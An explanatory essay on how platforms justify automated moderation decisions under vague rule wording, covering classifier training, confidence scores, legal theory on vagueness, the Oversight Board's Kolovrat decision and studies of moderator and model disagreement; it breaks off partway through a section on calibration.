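# Justifying automated content moderation decisions made under vague policy wording

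## How a written rule becomes an automated decision

Content moderation means screening what people post on an online platform and deciding, under a set of rules, what to leave up, take down or show to fewer people. Platforms write most of these rules themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their terms and conditions, and hardly any because someone had reported a post as illegal.

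Platform rules rely on ordinary words. A platform may forbid posts that "glorify" violence, "harass" other users or are "sexually suggestive". Each of these terms is vague, meaning it has borderline cases that its meaning does not settle. Software applies many such rules before any person has seen the post. A user whose post is removed can reasonably ask for a justification, an account of why the removal is right under the rules. When the rule depends on a vague term, its wording may support both removing the post and leaving it up. The term was given a more definite meaning before the post was removed, possibly by people who had no part in writing the rule.

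Platforms automate moderation because of the volume of content they handle. The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026) reports that TikTok took down 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and that automated systems removed 178 million of them (96.7%) before a moderator had reviewed them. allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations* puts the total at about 0.5% of everything uploaded, which implies roughly 37 billion uploads in three months. In the European Union, automated systems made 94.1% of some 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region by then, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

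TikTok is among the most automated platforms, but automation across the industry is harder to measure. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers the 630 million records that eight large platforms sent to the EU's public database of moderation decisions for the second half of 2025. About 91% of TikTok's records were labelled fully automated. None of Facebook's or Instagram's were, although their own transparency reports disclose extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual despite making them almost instantly.

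### The path of one post

Suppose a platform's public rule reads "Remove content that glorifies violence", and a user uploads a clip of a shopkeeper knocking down a burglar and captions it "Legend. More of this please". The platform's software scores the clip 0.97 for glorifying violence.

The clip's caption praises a man for hitting someone and asks for more of the same. It may also be praise for standing up to a thief, with the blow as a detail. The written rule supports either outcome, so the case is undecided and people can disagree about it in good faith.

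The process starts with the rule-writers, who have the authority to set and change the policy. At a large platform they are a policy team, and in a small forum they may be the volunteer moderators. Here they chose the word "glorifies" for the policy and published it.

The next step is the enforcement guidance, the detailed and often unpublished instructions that tell reviewers how to apply the public rule. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes a hierarchy running from platform-wide rules through policies for particular products to guidelines for annotators, the people who label example posts. TikTok's moderators work from regional playbooks that adapt its global guidelines to local laws, languages and cultures. A single sentence of guidance can decide whether the shopkeeper's clip stays up. The clip breaks the rule if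 that sentence counts any approval of a violent act as glorification, but not if it exempts self-defence. The rule-writers may draft the sentence themselves, but if an operations team or a regional office does, that group decides what "glorifies" means, and a user who reads only the public rule cannot tell.

Engineers and annotators control the model. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the company's artificial intelligence teams build general models that can recognise what is in a photo or process text, and its "integrity" teams build on these to make more specific models that predict violations. Palla and colleagues write that policy experts traditionally wrote guidelines and machine-learning teams put them into practice through labelled data, often with limited collaboration. This leaves room for a third party, the annotator, to decide what a vague word means.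 An annotator who is given a vigilante clip and finds nothing about self-defence in the guidance must still choose a label. That choice commits the annotator to a reading, the particular meaning that someone gives a vague term when applying it to a case, and the model then learns that reading from the training data.

The model gives each new post either a verdict or a confidence score, which people usually read as the probability that the label is right. The platform compares the score with a threshold, above which the system acts without a person. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, software scans each upload before it appears and automatically removes it where there is "a high degree of confidence" in a violation. Other suspected violations go to human reviewers. TikTok adds that it reserves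 automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity, and it told The Korea Times that people review bullying, misinformation and posts that depend on cultural context. Its software may struggle to tell a bottle of kombucha from alcohol, or a religious symbol from an extremist logo.

That safeguard depends on a person or system noticing the doubt. A platform can mark a whole category as difficult in advance, or it can rely on low scores to identify difficult posts. The shopkeeper's clip shows how the second method can fail. If annotators happened to label similar clips the same way, the model may return 0.97 even though the wording of the rule doesn't settle the case. Because that score is above the threshold, the clip never reaches the reviewers who handle ambiguous posts. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which readings of the rule a person will check, perhaps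 without having thought about the word "glorifies".

Removal is one of several possible actions. TikTok also lists warnings, suspended features and account bans, and it can leave a video up but keep it out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations. Choosing among these actions is also a policy decision, since a platform could interpret "glorifies" broadly when deciding what to keep out of recommendations and narrowly when deciding what to remove.

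The user then receives a notice, which EU law requires platforms to send and calls a statement of reasons. TikTok says it gives people the reason for a removal and a way to appeal. Human moderators at TikTok review the appeals. After an automatic removal, this may be the first time anyone at the company looks at the post, and it happens only if the uploader appeals. Viewers often cannot object on the uploader's behalf because nobody has seen the video. In Korea, 57.4% of the videos TikTok removed in the first quarter of 2026 had no views.

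Appeals do change outcomes. TikTok restored 8.8 million videos worldwide in that quarter, about 5% of those it removed. Across platforms in the EU, users have appealed 165 million decisions since the Digital Services Act gave them the right to do so, and the European Commission reports that 30% of those were reversed. Neither figure is an error rate, because users choose which decisions to contest and many contest none. When a policy term is vague, an appeal is better at catching a misapplied interpretation than one the rule-writers would have rejected, because the moderator who hears it presumably works from the same enforcement guidance. And since TikTok uses human moderation as feedback for its models, a reviewer's interpretation of one video can affect how the software treats later ones.

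### Two families of system

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples that returns a score for each category of violation. Annotators label thousands of posts under the guidelines, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the patterns in those labels. The model then scores posts that no annotator has seen, without using the written rule directly. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a primer for the civil-society organisation ECNL, notes that most machine-learning moderation systems learn from people's labels rather than the policy text, and traces many inconsistencies to this extra step. Palla and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to disagreement between annotators about the same post and to the fact that relabelling old data is often impractical when the guidelines change. A classifier can therefore keep applying an interpretation that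 the rule-writers have dropped.

The newer family uses large language models, systems trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions. For each decision, the platform gives the model the policy text and the post, an approach Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt. It needs no labelled dataset, and a policy change can take effect as soon as someone edits the text. The model can also return a written rationale with its verdict. Yet the word "glorifies" is as vague in a prompt as on a public page, and unless the prompt defines it, the model's interpretation depends on its training. Small changes to the prompt, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points, may also alter the output. To check whether a prompt conveys what the rule-writers meant, teams often compare the model's decisions with human labels, so the check still depends on how annotators interpret the policy.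 Platforms are now adopting these systems alongside the older ones. TikTok has begun using them, according to its filing, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta was testing similar tools while planning to rely less on outside moderation firms.

### Counting errors

Engineers judge both families by comparing their outputs with a set of answers they treat as correct. A false positive is a post the system removes even though it breaks no rule according to those answers. A false negative is a post that breaks the rule but stays up. The invented counts below describe 10,000 posts, 200 of which break the rule.

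| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| System removes it | 120 | 30 (false positives) |
| System leaves it up | 80 (false negatives) | 9,770 |

Precision is the share of removals that were right, here 120 out of 150, or 0.80. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system caught, here 120 out of 200, or 0.60. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the system then acts on fewer posts. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 + 0.60), or about 0.69, and it falls sharply if either is low. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts that the system handled correctly, is 98.9% here, only slightly above the 98% that a system would reach by removing nothing.

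The figures that platforms publish show the same gap. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues compared, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of only 0.52 for its automated moderation. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content, so low that the company may be defining recall differently. TikTok reported a recall of 0.938. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the same half-year. If these are the same statistic, it probably measures how much of the violating content TikTok found was handled by machines, and excludes posts that nobody caught.

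Vague terms create a further problem that better reporting would not fix. Someone has to supply the answers that count as correct, and for the word "glorifies" that means choosing an interpretation. Suppose 25 of the 120 correct removals in the table were clips like the shopkeeper's, and the people who supplied the answers treated any cheering for a violent act as glorification. If the rule-writers then say they never meant to cover self-defence, those 25 removals become false positives. Precision drops from 0.80 to 0.63 and recall from 0.60 to 0.54, even though the software's decisions are the same as before.

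To justify removing the shopkeeper's clip, a platform has to establish what "glorifies" meant in this decision, which might be approval of any violent act or only the celebration of cruelty. It also has to find out who chose that meaning, which could be the rule-writers, whoever drafted the guidance, or a few annotators working through a queue. The 0.97 score doesn't establish either. Even if such scores are well calibrated, this means only that about 97% of the labels scored 0.97 match the answers somebody gave. The clip could have received the same score whether or not the policy team had ever considered vigilante videos.

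## What makes policy wording vague, and how human moderators apply it

Most posts are easy to judge under a rule against glorifying violence. A video that sets footage of a massacre to triumphant music breaks the rule, and a recipe does not. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) used a rule banning vehicles from a park to explain how easy and hard cases arise under the same words. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates have only some of a car's features, and English speakers have no settled convention about whether to call them vehicles.

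Hart called the clear applications of a rule its core and the doubtful ones its penumbra. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart was responding to the legal realists, who he thought had focused on difficult appeals and so underestimated how often the law is clear. The shopkeeper's clip, like those appeals, is not typical. On a large platform, though, even a small penumbra contains many posts. If 1% of TikTok's removals fell within it, that would be about 1.8 million videos a quarter.

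Hart wrote that in the penumbra, the person applying the rule can only ask whether the new case resembles the plain one "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. The answer may be well reasoned, but it is "in effect a choice". A moderator who compares the shopkeeper's clip with praise for a massacre will find approval of violence in both but cruelty in only one, and the word "glorifies" does not determine which feature matters.

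### Sources of doubt

People call a rule vague for several reasons, and a remedy for one kind of doubt may do nothing for another.

Some doubts are a matter of degree. In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of the same book, Hart mentions a man with "a fringe of hair here and there", who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Approval of violence also comes in degrees, from "fair enough" under a news report to a song in the attacker's honour. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review difficult moderation decisions, dealt with a related problem in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022). It overturned the removal of a news outlet's post about a positive Taliban announcement on education for women and girls. Favourable news about such a group lies somewhere between neutral reporting and support. Rule-writers can reduce these doubts by giving examples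 on each side of the line, although exactly where they draw it will be somewhat arbitrary.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) quotes Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which covers content that "glorifies, supports or represents" hateful ideologies. "Represents" can mean either "depicts" or "acts on behalf of", and a history teacher's slide of a Nazi rally represents Nazism only in the first sense. A short definition usually removes this kind of ambiguity, but it doesn't help when the post itself is ambiguous, as when a user shares a symbol that both neo-Nazis and harmless hobbyists display.

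Rule-makers also face cases they never imagined. Hart used the term "open texture" for uncertainty at the borders of rules in general, and traced it to two limits on rule-makers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are partly unsettled too. People who ban cars to keep a park quiet have decided that quiet matters more than driving there, but they have not yet decided whether it also matters more than the enjoyment of a child who turns up with an electric toy car. Similarly, a policy team that had footage of real attacks in mind may have no view on an AI-generated clip of two mayors fighting a duel with swords. If it has none, studying the word "glorifies" more closely won't reveal one, so someone with authority has to decide.

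Other terms call for a value judgement. Two moderators can agree about everything a picture shows, and about the dictionary meaning of "degrading", yet disagree about whether the picture is degrading because they have different views of dignity or sex. Hart found the same difficulty in laws that require a "fair rate". Extreme prices are clearly unfair, but between the extremes he saw only reasonable compromises among conflicting interests, with no "uniquely correct answer". More detailed guidance can help moderators apply "degrading" more consistently, but only if whoever writes it chooses one side of the disagreement.

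Sometimes the wording is clear but the result looks wrong. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but as Schauer recounts, Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule applies to it without knowing the rule's purpose. A platform that bans pictures of corpses faces the same question when an investigator posts evidence of a war crime. Hart accepted that nobody can list every exception in advance, but he thought such rules still bind people: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Meta has named some of its exceptions. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024), a university project that analyses speech cases, tags one Oversight Board decision with Meta's "newsworthiness" and "spirit of the policy" allowances.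 Judging by its name, the second allowance seems to appeal to a rule's purpose, much as Fuller did.

The shopkeeper's clip combines several of these doubts. Its caption is warm but not ecstatic, which raises a question of degree, and people disagree about whether vigilantes deserve praise. Self-defence may also be an exception the rule-writers would have added if asked.

### Why rule-writers choose vague words

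Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content a lawmaker settles in advance, from standards, whose content a court or official supplies after someone has acted. "Do not drive above 50 km/h" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. In an economic analysis, *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more afterwards because people have to interpret them when deciding how to act.

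The choice between precise rules and vague standards depends partly on volume. Suppose a policy team could spend €50,000 working out which vigilante clips count as glorification, and that reviewers would otherwise spend an extra €0.20 on each clip. The advance work pays for itself after 250,000 clips. On cost alone, a large platform should write precise rules for common situations and keep standards for rare ones. Automation strengthens the case for precise rules, because the platform has to give its software a meaning for "glorifies" before the post arrives.

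Precise rules also cause errors. Kaplow discusses the concern that rules are both overinclusive, covering cases they shouldn't, and underinclusive, missing cases they should cover. A rule against approvingly captioned videos of one person striking another would remove boxing highlights but leave up a written tribute to a gunman. Hart warned that lawmakers who fix a word's meaning too rigidly settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

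People can also work around precise rules. Just Security's *Vague by Design* describes extremists who write "f4r-r!ght" to get past a filter for "far-right", or use 88 as a code for "Heil Hitler". A fixed word list misses these terms until someone adds them. A ban on glorifying Nazism covers a new code immediately, as long as whoever applies the ban recognises it. Vague wording may also make a policy easier to adopt, since colleagues who disagree about vigilantes can still agree to prohibit "glorifying violence" and postpone the argument.

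A platform can try to get both benefits by publishing a vague rule and giving its reviewers detailed guidance in private. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when the detail is supplied. In moderation, it also matters who can read the detail. Private guidance works as a rule for reviewers, who know its content before they see a post, but as a standard for users, who may learn its content only when their post is removed.

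In the United States, courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is worded so loosely that it encourages arbitrary enforcement. This constitutional doctrine limits governments, not a private company's terms of service. International human rights law has a comparable requirement, called legality, for restrictions on expression. Under the UN's General Comment No. 34, a rule must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and must guide those who enforce it without giving them "unfettered discretion". The Oversight Board applies this test to Meta, which has committed itself to the UN's principles on business and human rights. Detailed but secret guidance can meet the requirement to guide enforcers and still fail the test, because users cannot adjust their conduct to rules they cannot see.

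### The Kolovrat decision

In April 2016 an Instagram user posted an image of a blonde woman with a scarf over the lower half of her face. The scarf showed the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat, a type of swastika that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. The caption expressed pride in being Slavic, described the Kolovrat as a symbol of faith, war, peace, hate and love, and hoped that the user's people would "wake up". In November 2024 Meta referred this post and two others to the Oversight Board. Meta removed this one after its specialists found a violation. The Board published its decision in June 2025.

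Meta's public policy defines glorification to include defending the violent or hateful acts of a designated entity, one that Meta has listed as dangerous, and celebrating such acts as an achievement. Meta also designates ideologies, including white nationalism. Even with this definition, Meta and the members of its Oversight Board reached three different conclusions about the Kolovrat post. Meta classed it as a "reference" to white nationalism, a looser category than glorification. A majority of the Board found that it glorified white nationalism, citing the Slavic army, the call to wake up and a line about following dreams "to the death". A minority found neither a reference nor glorification. It disputed any automatic link between white nationalism and Slavic pride, which also has cultural and historical meanings, and suggested that Meta could have stopped recommending the post instead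 of removing it.

Meta and the majority agreed that the post should be removed but disagreed about why. Anyone who saw only the outcome would miss that disagreement and learn little about which other posts Meta would remove.

The Board had less trouble with the other two posts. One showed a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika and a shirt that read "Defend Europe" in Fraktur, a typeface sometimes associated with the Nazis. Its caption surrounded the Odal rune, an old letter that the Nazis appropriated, with symbols forming a rifle. The Board reasoned that each signal might be innocent alone but that together they amounted to explicit glorification. The other post included the same rune, a drawing with a sword, a quotation from the German writer Ernst Jünger and a neutral account of the rune's history. It stayed up because the sword was only one indicator of violence.

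Meta limits how much of this judgement its ordinary reviewers exercise. It treats a few notorious symbols as violations in themselves. For a much larger group, which includes the Kolovrat, reviewers remove the symbol unless they see an allowable context such as political discussion. A few symbols, including the Odal rune, have common harmless uses, and for these Meta relies on escalation, sending cases to a team with authority to decide them. Assigning a symbol to one of these groups largely determines how closely anyone will look at its context. Meta told the Board that it had not completed a systematic audit of the shortest lists, those for notorious symbols and for symbols with common harmless uses. If a user's intent remains unclear, Meta removes the post by default.

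The Board also learned that Meta's internal definition of a "reference" was broader than the public one. The public policy covers references that are unclear or lack context, and the internal definition adds incidental depictions and symbols. Just Security points out that under the internal definition, Meta could remove a historical photograph just because a Kolovrat appears in the background. The Board recommended that Meta publish the internal definition. In a 2021 case about a shared Al Jazeera post, the Board had already asked Meta to publish criteria and examples for exceptions such as neutral discussion.

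Just Security considers the removals defensible but argues that the Board's remedy is too narrow. It finds that four passages on hateful ideologies in the public policy set different thresholds. Meta bans unclear references in two of them, says that it "may" remove such references in another, and bans only "explicit" glorification, support and representation in the last. Publishing a definition of "reference" would not reconcile these passages, because they would contradict one another even if every word were precise.

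That criticism of the policy is persuasive, but Just Security overstates the Board's finding when it says the internal definition violated international law. The Board expressed concern about the definition and made a non-binding recommendation. It found Meta's handling of all three posts consistent with the company's human rights responsibilities, though a minority dissented on the first post. Because the majority found that the Kolovrat post glorified white nationalism, it did not have to justify the post's removal under the unclear term "reference".

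### How Reddit moderators disagree

The Board had several months and outside research to help it review three posts. Volunteer moderators on Reddit, a network of separately run forums called subreddits, work under time pressure and sometimes undo one another's decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses those reversals to measure how often moderators disagree.

The dataset comes from moderation logs that 24 subreddits had chosen to publish. It includes only approvals and removals, which total 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments over five years, ending when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Bots took 44.1% of the actions. Most of the subreddits were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so the results may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

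In the study, a case is a comment together with every decision about it. A case is disputed, or in the "gray area", if at least two different moderators, human or bot, took opposing actions. In one example, a bot removes a comment because of a filtered word, a person restores it and a second person removes it again. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct answer.

By this definition, disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of moderation actions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as one case in seven. The share of comments may be lower, because each disputed case contains at least two actions. If the 578,251 in their calculation are actions, moderators disputed at most about 8% of the comments.

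Many of these disputes had little to do with vague policy wording. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95.49% of the time, compared with 31.33% when a human did. One keyword filter meant to catch racism removed a comment whose writer cheerfully called himself a "europoor". Another matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched" and removed the comment under a ban on transgender topics. The share of disputes that bots caused is unclear, because Alipour and colleagues report both that 53.86% of disputed cases involved only humans and that 87% began with a bot and ended with a human, without reconciling the two figures.

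The reasons moderators recorded are more informative about wording, but only 594,000 comments, about 16% of the total, had usable ones. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit descend on another to disrupt it, were also more common among disputes. Moderators often have to guess the writer's intent to judge such comments. Format rules, such as length limits, leave less to interpret and accounted for almost 11% of undisputed cases.

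When one human moderator overruled another, the one who overruled had on average 51 days' more experience as a moderator. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference, and whose decision stands may depend as much on seniority as on who is right.

The study then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, split evenly between approvals and removals. Each model received the subreddit's name, description and rules, and decided whether to approve or remove the comment it was shown. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced set.

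| Type of case | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only humans involved | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot involved | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, only humans involved | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot involved | 0.38–0.51 |

The models did no better than chance on cases where human moderators disagreed. Their scores were modest even where the moderators had agreed, perhaps because their input included the comment but not the surrounding conversation.

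A second test measured how much a comment's text helps predict the final action. Alipour and colleagues trained a smaller model and used it to calculate log₂ p(action | text) − log₂ p(action) for each comment. The score is about 0.68 if the text raises the probability of the final action from 0.5 to 0.8, and about −1.32 if it lowers the probability to 0.2. Disputes between humans generally scored lower than undisputed human decisions. Disputes involving a bot scored higher, as one would expect if many of them began with an obvious mistake.

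The study gives a statistical estimate of how matches differ between removals and approvals, instead of reporting a match rate for each. It compares the predictions of Llama 70B, the language model that Alipour and colleagues judged best, with human moderators' actions in disputed cases. The odds of a match were about 15% lower for approvals than for removals. At the statistical model's baseline, this corresponds to Llama matching about 53% of removals and 49% of approvals. The differences between communities were larger, with the baseline ranging from about 46% in some subreddits to 60% in others.

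None of the six models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and newer systems may do better, especially if they can read the whole conversation. Alipour and colleagues doubt that more capable models will be enough, because the disputed cases are inherently harder.

Part of the difficulty is that the "correct" answer in a disputed case is whichever decision was made last. At least one moderator chose the opposite, and the answer would have been reversed if that moderator had acted last. Hart used the official scorer in a game to explain why a final decision need not be correct. The scorer's ruling settles the result, but it can still be wrong where the scoring rule has a clear meaning. Removing a comment because of the word "entrenched" is wrong in this way, even if it is the final decision. Where the rule leaves the scorer a choice, the ruling still settles the result, but a different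 ruling would not have been a mistake.

Some posts may have no single correct label. A test that requires one will penalise a model for choosing another outcome that the rule permits, and reward it for guessing which moderator acted last. Keeping every moderator's label would at least separate split decisions from unanimous ones. Another approach is to ask whether a decision is defensible, meaning that someone could derive it from the written rules, even if they could also derive a different one. Removing the shopkeeper's clip and leaving it up could both be defensible, but removing the "entrenched" comment would not be.

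## Classifiers trained on labelled posts, and what their confidence scores measure

Outsiders rarely see how a platform collects the labels that train its classifiers. Perspective API is an exception, because Jigsaw, the Google unit that built it, published much of its documentation and code. The API scores comments for "toxicity", a term at least as vague as "glorifies".

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the closure as part of a broader shift towards moderation by language models. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from it for researchers who need shared tools for measuring online speech. Perspective's history is still useful because other classifiers' scores are produced by the same steps.

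### From guidance to labels

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how Jigsaw trained its main model. Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments and told them that a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. The instructions included eight examples, and Jigsaw tested the workers on comments for which it had already chosen the correct answers. At least ten workers then rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label.

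These choices all narrowed the meaning of "toxic". The test favoured workers who agreed with Jigsaw about the sample comments. Without seeing the rest of the conversation, workers could not tell an insult between friends from one between strangers. Combining the ratings hid disagreement. Under a majority vote, a comment that six of ten workers call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten do.

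The choice of annotators also affects the labels. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A company that recruits different annotators can therefore end up with a different working definition of toxicity, even if it never edits its guidance.

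Some labels were created for purposes other than training a model. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million comments dating back to 2007, along with the tags its moderators had used to record why they rejected some of them. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that most rejections carried the single tag "inflammatory", and that the team would probably have used finer tags if it had known what they would be used for. Jigsaw trained a model on this archive to predict which comments a Times moderator would reject. Other news outlets adopted the model, so the Times's moderation habits influenced what readers could say on those outlets' sites.

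Large platforms try to leave less to the annotator's judgement. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the moderation company Zentropi, says that policy teams generally intend the rules for frontline reviewers to be "black and white codes", which reviewers apply with as little personal judgement as possible. Engineers then train classifiers to predict the reviewers' decisions.

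Consistent labels are easy to misread under this arrangement because reviewers can agree for different reasons. If the guidance counts any approval of a violent act as glorification, nearly all reviewers will label the shopkeeper's clip a violation, and their agreement will show only that they understood the guidance. If the guidance doesn't mention self-defence, reviewers may still agree because they share a background or copy one another's earlier decisions, and the classifier will then receive the same labels as in the first case.

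### What the training process rewards

To train on these labels, engineers first need to represent each post as numbers. Perspective did this by replacing each word with a long list of coordinates learned from large collections of text, so that words with similar uses had similar coordinates. A neural network combines such inputs into a single number, z, and a standard function converts z into a score q between 0 and 1:

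q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training program compares q with the label y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and calculates a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

A score of 0.97 gives a loss of 0.03 if the annotator labelled the post a violation, and 3.51 if the annotator did not. The program repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over the training posts.

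Now take a group of posts that look alike to the network, such as clips of shopkeepers hitting burglars with approving captions. If annotators labelled a share a of them as violations, the average loss for giving the whole group a score of q is:

L(q) = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is −a/q + (1 − a)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = a. The loss rises on either side of that point, so the network's average loss is lowest when its score equals the fraction of clips that annotators labelled as violations. If that fraction is 70%, a score of 0.70 gives an average loss of 0.61 and a score of 0.97 gives 1.07.

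*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that a model minimises its average loss only if it recovers the true probability of each label given the input. The written policy is not part of this calculation. A perfectly trained classifier therefore returns the probability that the annotators would have labelled a given post "glorifies", however they interpreted the word.

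A classifier trained on majority-vote labels estimates the probability that most annotators on a panel would call a post a violation. This can be far higher than the share of annotators who would. For example, if each annotator independently has a 70% chance of labelling a post a violation, the chance that most of a five-person panel will do so is about 84%.

| Annotators per post | Probability that the majority label is "violation" |
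|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 21 | 0.97 |

If each training post is labelled by a majority vote of 21 annotators, an ideal classifier would score the clip 0.97 even though three annotators in ten would leave it up. If the platform had trained on individual labels instead, the ideal score would be 0.70. Both scores are correct, but the first is the probability that a majority of the panel would remove the clip, and the second is the probability that a single annotator would. Someone who sees only the 0.97 can't tell how much annotators disagreed, and the panel size, which affects the score, may have depended on the labelling budget.

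### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Classifiers trained on the same labelled posts can still classify a given post differently. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the network's starting parameters and the order in which it processes the training examples. They kept the 35 versions with error rates close to that of a leading public model, then compared how those versions classified posts from four public datasets.

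On 34.2% of the posts, at least two of the 35 classifiers disagreed with each other. A randomly chosen pair disagreed on 8.3% of the posts. When the researchers repeated this with a different classifier and training set, keeping 16 of 20 versions, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

The 34.2% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because one classifier differing from the rest is enough to put a post in that group, and training more classifiers can only enlarge it. On the disputed posts, the typical split was about 86% to 14%, or 30 classifiers against five. Coin-flipping would split 35 judges almost evenly, so Gomez and colleagues exaggerate when they compare this to a judge who flips a coin in a third of cases. The 8.3% figure is a better guide to the effect on users, because it is the chance that retraining with another seed would change the verdict on a randomly chosen post.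 Even that rate would affect a great many posts on a large platform.

The test material was also difficult. The public model used as the benchmark was 83.4% accurate on the dataset it was trained for, but only 58% to 68% accurate on the other three. Difficulty is only part of the explanation, since the retrained classifiers disagreed with each other on 28.6% of posts even in the familiar dataset.

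Two further datasets included each annotator's label. The classifiers' predictions differed more on sentences that had divided the annotators, although nothing in their training had marked those sentences as contentious. Their predictions also differed on some sentences that the annotators had labelled unanimously. A platform therefore can't conclude that its rule is unclear when its models' predictions differ on a post, because the cause may be unstable training.

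Gomez and colleagues object on legal grounds to the randomness of the conflicts more than to their number. In their view, a 34% conflict rate would be acceptable if it came from clear and explainable differences in how the classifiers made decisions. A restriction on speech that depends on a random seed has no such explanation, and nobody can detect the problem by examining one deployed model. The conflict rate also varied by the group targeted. In the main experiment, the classifiers conflicted on 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts and around 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones.

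Later research, much of it outside moderation, has tried to measure and reduce these conflicts. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that developers report how much equally good models disagree about each individual. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests an algorithm that adjusts two conflicting models until they roughly agree, in theory without making either less accurate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) presents methods that reduce conflict at some loss of accuracy. A study of reoffending predictions, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), concludes that the problem may be much milder than worst-case figures suggest, because models that differ in principle can still make mostly the same predictions. That supports giving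 more weight to the 8.3% than to the 34.2%.

Newer systems still have this problem. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that were given the social network Bluesky's moderation policy. The models usually assigned the same label, but when their labels differed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. People who compared the conflicting decisions often disagreed with each other too. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

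A platform could average the scores of many classifiers to reduce the effect of the random seed. But the average would still reproduce the annotators' reading of "glorifies", since every classifier learned from the same labels.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its labels prove right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as:

P(predicted label = true label | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

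Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. Because few posts receive exactly the same score, researchers group predictions with similar confidence into bins. They then calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

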